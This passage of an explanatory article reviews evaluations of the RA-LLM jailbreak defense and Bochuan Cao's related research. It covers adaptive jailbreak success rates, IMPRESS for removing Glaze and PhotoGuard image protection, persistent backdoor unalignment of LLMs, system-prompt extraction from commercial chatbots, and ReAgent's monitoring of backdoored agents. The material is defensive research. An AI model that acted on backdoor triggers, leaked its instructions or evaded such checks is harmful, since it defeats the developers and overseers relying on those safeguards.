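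Their comparison with SmoothLLM should also be read with some caution. RA-LLM had the lower attack success rate in 19 of the 20 cells, but they ran SmoothLLM with a single copy of the prompt, which removes its majority vote, and they do not give RA-LLM's settings.

### Harmless prompts

Cao and colleagues found that RA-LLM rejected almost no harmless prompts, but Xu and colleagues found many more rejections when they tested it on 805 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for chat models. RA-LLM let through 88.4% of the prompts on Llama 2, 75.5% on Vicuna and 83.4% on GPT-3.5. Two other defenses let through more. SmoothLLM let through 93.8%, 89.1% and 94.2% on the same models, and Bergeron let through more than 98% on every model.

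The Vicuna figure may be a copying error, since it corresponds to 608 of 805 prompts, the same count as for the perplexity filter one row above. But the other two models also show far more rejections than the original tests did.

The choice of prompts probably explains most of the difference. Cao and colleagues used search queries, which are short and mostly ask for a fact. AlpacaEval prompts are longer and more varied, and an instruction to write or edit something may stop making sense when 30% of it is missing. The model may then give a confused reply that the alignment check counts as a refusal. Even if the model gave such replies to only 17% of the copies of every harmless prompt, RA-LLM at its default settings would reject about 24% of the prompts.

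Li and colleagues measured answer quality on 200 AlpacaEval prompts by win rate, the share of answers that a judge model rates above those of an older OpenAI model. RA-LLM lowered the win rate from 72.2% to 23.8% on Vicuna, and by 34 to 55 percentage points on the other three models.

The drop in win rate from 72.2% to 23.8% is too large to fit with the other evidence. If RA-LLM returns the original answer whenever it accepts a prompt, the win rate can fall only when it rejects a prompt whose answer would have won. It would therefore have to reject at least 48 of every 100 harmless prompts to cause this drop. Xu and colleagues used the same version of Vicuna and the same prompt collection, and RA-LLM rejected about half that many. Either the settings were much stricter than in their test, or the answers did not come from the original prompts.

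Xu and colleagues also found that RA-LLM and SmoothLLM took much longer to process a prompt than the other defenses and scaled poorly to complex natural-language inputs, but they gave no timings.

### An adaptive attack

The adaptive attacks by Cao and colleagues had mostly failed. Li and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo directly against each defended model, with up to 20 attempts per request. The table shows AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on HarmBench.

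| Defense | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 40.3% | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 26.3% | 21.3% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| RA-LLM | 10.3% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| EvoDefense | 6.3% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 11.3% |

RA-LLM did better than SmoothLLM on all four models and matched EvoDefense on Vicuna. It also slowed the attack, with the average number of attempts on Vicuna rising from 7.5 to 15.8. This is probably RA-LLM's best result in any outside test, because EvoDefense had the advantage of training on AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, while RA-LLM requires no training.

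The adaptive attack is still not a worst case for RA-LLM. On three of the four models, it did slightly worse than the static version of AutoDAN-Turbo, so the search again failed to find the best available attack. AutoDAN-Turbo is also a general-purpose method that makes no specific attempt to write prompts that survive deletion.

### Refusal phrases and newer models

Xu and colleagues criticized RA-LLM, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check for relying on fixed lists of phrases, which often misclassify harmless replies as refusals. They also compared several automatic judges with their own hand-labeled responses. Matching a fixed set of phrases was 78% accurate, compared with 87% for GPT-4 and 92% for a small classifier trained on their labels. This test measured how well the judges identified harmful responses, which is harder than spotting refusals, so RA-LLM's alignment check may be more than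 78% accurate.

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so any refusal comes after the reasoning. If RA-LLM checks only the first 10 tokens of output, it will find reasoning rather than a stock refusal phrase and count the copy as answered. It would then accept almost every prompt. A defender could let the model finish reasoning on each copy, but this would remove most of the savings from generating only short openings. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per copy, checking 20 copies would take over 20,000 tokens instead of 200.

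The other difficulty is that a model can respond safely without refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to do this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Their helpfulness scale, as Li and colleagues summarize it, has four levels, from lowest to highest: a flat refusal, safety information, partial help or a safe alternative, and a complete answer.

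Responses at the two middle levels may contain no refusal phrase. This is harmless when the model responds that way to the full prompt, because the user gets a safe answer. But a jailbreak could work on the full prompt and draw only safe partial answers from the shortened copies. RA-LLM would count those answers as evidence that the prompt is harmless and return the harmful response. The special refusal token that Cao and colleagues suggested would not help, because the model has not refused the shortened copies. The defender would need a classifier that judges the content of each response and reads more than the first 10 tokens.

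RA-LLM might do better on newer models. Li and colleagues did not test it on the three commercial models in their study (GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), but they did test SmoothLLM, which also damages prompts. SmoothLLM lowered the win rate by 8 to 11 percentage points on those models, compared with 35 to 59 points on the four open models. More capable models seem to cope better with garbled text, so they might also give fewer confused replies to RA-LLM's shortened copies of prompts.

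The defense is less necessary for the same three models, to varying degrees. When they had no added protection, PAIR succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.1% on GPT-5 and 30.6% on Gemini 3 Flash. So few of these attacks succeeded on Claude that preventing them might not justify rejecting even a small share of harmless prompts.

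## Cao's other research on attacks and defenses

Bochuan Cao started a doctorate at Penn State in August 2022, after earning a bachelor's degree from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Cao's adviser is Jinghui Chen, a co-author of the RA-LLM paper. Cao's stated interests include the trustworthiness and security of language models and the safety and privacy of image generators. Cao has interned at Baidu, Bosch and ByteDance and was looking for research and faculty posts for 2026, but a paper from May 2026 still lists Cao at Penn State. Cao's public record consists of papers, all with several authors, which give little evidence of Cao's personal views.

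### Removing invisible protection from images

Artists and photographers can disrupt image generators by making changes to their images that people barely notice. Glaze (2023) is meant to stop people from training a generator on an artist's work to imitate its style. PhotoGuard (2023) is meant to stop people from using a generator to make realistic fake edits of a photo.

Glaze and PhotoGuard both target latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder compresses an image into a set of numbers, the diffusion process works on those numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Glaze changes a painting so that its encoding resembles that of a painting in another style. PhotoGuard pushes the encoding or the final output toward something irrelevant, such as a plain gray image.

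In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these changes can be detected. When a diffusion model reconstructs an ordinary image without a text prompt, the result looks much like the original, but the reconstruction of a protected image is visibly different. In one example, the reconstruction of a Monet protected by Glaze looked closer to a Cubist painting.

IMPRESS uses this mismatch to remove the protection. Starting from the protected image x′, it searches for an image x that minimizes

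‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − Δ, 0)

E and D are the encoder and decoder, and LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. The first term is small if encoding and decoding the image changes it little. The second penalizes x if its visible difference from x′ exceeds Δ, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search does not require the original, unprotected image.

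The researchers tested Glaze on eight painters. For each, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 paintings and generated imitations. An imitation counted as successful if a classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ranked the painter's genre in the top three of about 40. The table shows the success rate when the training paintings were unprotected, protected by Glaze, and protected by Glaze but then processed with IMPRESS.

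| Painter | Unprotected | Glaze | Glaze, then IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camille Pissarro | 80% | 2% | 88% |
| Paul Cézanne | 93% | 6% | 73% |
| Claude Monet | 93% | 20% | 95% |
| Pyotr Konchalovsky | 76% | 34% | 68% |
| Childe Hassam | 99% | 53% | 95% |
| Eugène Boudin | 98% | 70% | 95% |
| Raphael Kirchner | 88% | 77% | 91% |
| Albrecht Dürer | 99% | 78% | 91% |
| Average | 90.8% | 42.5% | 87.0% |

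Glaze gave Kirchner and Dürer little protection even before anyone tried to remove it. A second classifier, built from a diffusion model, gave averages of 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. After IMPRESS, it classified only 61% of the Pissarro imitations and 65% of the Hassam imitations as successful, so the removal was less complete than the table suggests. Saving the protected paintings as low-quality JPEGs, or shrinking and enlarging them, brought the second classifier's average to about 68%.

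These tests have two weaknesses. The classifiers recognize genres, so an imitation of Monet could pass by looking generally Impressionist. The researchers also tested their own reconstruction of Glaze, based on the April 2023 version of its paper, so the results may not apply to later releases. They did strengthen its protection by using Cubism, the most effective style they tried, as the target for every painter. When they picked targets at random, as the Glaze paper describes, imitations succeeded 59.8% of the time even without IMPRESS.

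The PhotoGuard results are less clear. The researchers took 80 photos of people and had a diffusion model change each background to an airplane. They measured how closely the edits of protected photos matched the edits of the unprotected originals. On SSIM, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, IMPRESS raised the match from 0.41 to 0.49, while ordinary JPEG compression raised it to 0.52. IMPRESS did slightly better than JPEG on two other measures. The results mainly show that PhotoGuard's protection was fragile, since even JPEG compression weakened it.

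The researchers also tried to strengthen Glaze by adding a penalty for images that change when reconstructed. At its best setting, the new version held the imitation rate to 40.8%, but IMPRESS raised it to 81.9%. They suspect that the two goals conflict, because Glaze works by making the model misinterpret the painting, while the penalty favors images that the model can reproduce accurately.

Such protection may deter casual copying, but it is risky for artists to rely on. An artist cannot update copies of a protected painting that others have already downloaded, so the protection has to withstand removal methods that appear later. Cao and colleagues present IMPRESS as a way to test future protections, but its public code can also remove existing ones.

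### Attacks on alignment

Several of Cao's papers deal with ways to make an aligned model misbehave. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2024), by Yuanpu Cao, Bochuan Cao and Jinghui Chen, is about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The paper showed that a backdoored model could pass safety tests, answer harmful requests when the trigger was present, and continue to do so after further safety training.

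In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2024), Hangfan Zhang, Bochuan Cao and colleagues concluded that alignment does not really prevent open models from being misused. Someone who runs such a model can obtain harmful answers by interfering with how it generates text, without retraining it or writing a clever prompt.

RA-LLM is not designed for these situations, because it relies on the model to refuse plain harmful requests. If someone has altered the model's weights so that it answers such requests, the model does not refuse the shortened copies of the prompt, and RA-LLM accepts the prompt. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave RA-LLM out.

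A backdoored model is less clear-cut because it still refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent. At RA-LLM's default settings, a one-token trigger would be missing from about 30% of the copies of the prompt. If the model refused all of those copies and answered the rest, RA-LLM would reject the prompt about 76% of the time. But if a trigger still works with some of its words missing, it could work in nearly every copy. The RA-LLM paper reports no tests on backdoored models.

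*WordGame*, a preprint by Tianrong Zhang, Bochuan Cao and colleagues, describes a jailbreak that disguises both the harmful request and the answer. This attack is probably hard for RA-LLM to defend against, for the same reason as the cipher attack in Chen and colleagues' tests. Cao was the lead author of *Is Your Jailbreaking Prompt Truly Effective for Large Language Models?*, a 2024 workshop paper.

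Cao's other backdoor paper as lead author, *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024, with Jia and colleagues), is about classifiers rather than language models. It shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to a trained classifier by changing a few of its parameters, without training data or retraining. In the paper's tests, the attack worked every time, reduced accuracy on normal inputs by less than 3%, and got past six defenses. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, some detection methods cannot find the backdoor and fine-tuning cannot remove it. The attack is a risk for anyone who downloads a model from a public site, since a third party could alter a popular model and upload it again.

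### Protecting hidden instructions

Companies often customize a chatbot with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Competitors who obtain the prompt can copy the product. In *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), Cao, Li and colleagues got GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 to reveal their system prompts, even though developers had trained models to refuse such requests. The researchers informed the affected companies before publishing.

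The researchers argue that refusal training "can only indirectly alleviate" the problem. A model must be able to repeat text from its context to summarize or quote a document, so developers cannot remove that ability. They can only train the model to recognize suspicious requests, and a new kind of request may get through.

Their defense, SysVec, replaces the text of the system prompt with a vector, a list of numbers that SysVec adds to the model's internal activations at one layer. To find the vector, the researchers collect the model's answers to 800 questions with and without the written prompt. They then adjust the vector to make the answers given with the prompt more likely and those given without it less likely. This takes about 27 minutes on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card.

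They tested SysVec on three open models with system prompts from five real ChatGPT applications. GPT-4o rated how closely the leaked text matched the real prompt, from 1 (least similar) to 10. SysVec scored lowest against all ten attacks on every model. The table shows the attack that worked best against each undefended model. The middle column gives the best result from three defenses that keep the system prompt as text and add warnings, examples or separators.

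| Model | No defense | Best text-based defense | SysVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.14 | 6.30 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.43 | 7.61 | 3.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.44 | 7.00 | 3.68 |

Scores above 3 suggest some of the gist still leaks. This is hard to avoid because a chatbot that follows its instructions reveals something about them in every answer.

SysVec had little effect on the quality of the answers. GPT-4o scored Llama 3's answers on how well they followed the system prompt and answered the question, and the average was 7.32 with SysVec, 7.35 with the written prompt and 3.49 with no prompt. SysVec scored higher than the written prompt in long conversations. After 15 rounds with Llama 2, the written prompt's score had fallen to the minimum of 1, while SysVec's was 7.74.

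Cao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how SysVec works, has a copy of the same model and can see the target's output probabilities. In a test on one application, this attacker trained an imitation vector that scored 6.89, close to the real vector's 7.80. Turning the imitation back into text worked poorly, scoring 3.35 on average. SysVec therefore protects the wording of a system prompt better than the behavior it produces. SysVec also requires access to the model's weights, and developers have to retrain the vector whenever they change the prompt.

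In a later, less favorable test, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) classed SysVec among defenses that resist leaks well but make applications less useful. Their defense, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds a trained vector sequence that directs the model's attention back to the instruction not to reveal it. They report that AREA protected about as well as SysVec and a similar defense, with average usability more than 33% higher. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of applications, since Cao and colleagues measured answer quality on only five.

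Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 leaked their system prompts. About 52% of those that leaked had explicit instructions against revealing them.

### Detecting backdoors in AI agents

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), on which Cao is the third of five authors, presents ReAgent, a defense for users who download an AI agent that may contain a backdoor. RA-LLM, by contrast, assumes that the model is sound and the prompt may be malicious.

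The agents in this study write down a thought before each action. ReAgent uses the agent's own language model to make two checks:

- After each step, it checks whether the action fits the thought. For example, an agent that plans to search a file should not delete it.
- At the end of the task, it reconstructs the user's instruction from the agent's thoughts and compares the result with the real instruction.

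An attacker who keeps the malicious behavior out of the agent's thoughts risks being caught by the first check, and one who includes it risks being caught by the second. The researchers tested ReAgent on agents that managed files, edited databases or shopped online. The ranges below cover three language models and two types of backdoor. The alternative defenses were rephrasing the instruction, pruning the model, and comparing several of its answers.

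| Task | Attacks that evaded ReAgent | Attacks that evaded the best alternative | ReAgent's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| File management | 24–47% | 46–78% | 3–6% |
| Databases | 2–33% | 88–94% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 82–94% | 12–24% |

ReAgent missed far fewer attacks than the alternatives, but in several tests it still missed nearly half. It is least effective when the malicious action fits the instruction. If a user asks for sneakers and the backdoor makes the agent always choose Adidas, the purchase still matches the request. Another weakness is that the second check runs at the end of the task, when the agent may already have deleted the files.

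ReAgent also depends on a compromised model to judge its own behavior. The researchers assume that the model can still reason normally, which is plausible for the backdoors they tested. An attacker who knew about ReAgent might also train the agent to pass its checks. Still, the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes dedicated defenses against agent backdoors as comparatively scarce.

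Cao's most recent work also includes making agents more capable. *SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), on which Cao is third author, presents a method for improving the files of reusable instructions that agents consult for specialized tasks. The method diagnoses what went wrong in earlier attempts and edits the files accordingly. On two tests involving spreadsheets and tables, it beat the strongest comparable method by an average of 6.7 percentage points.
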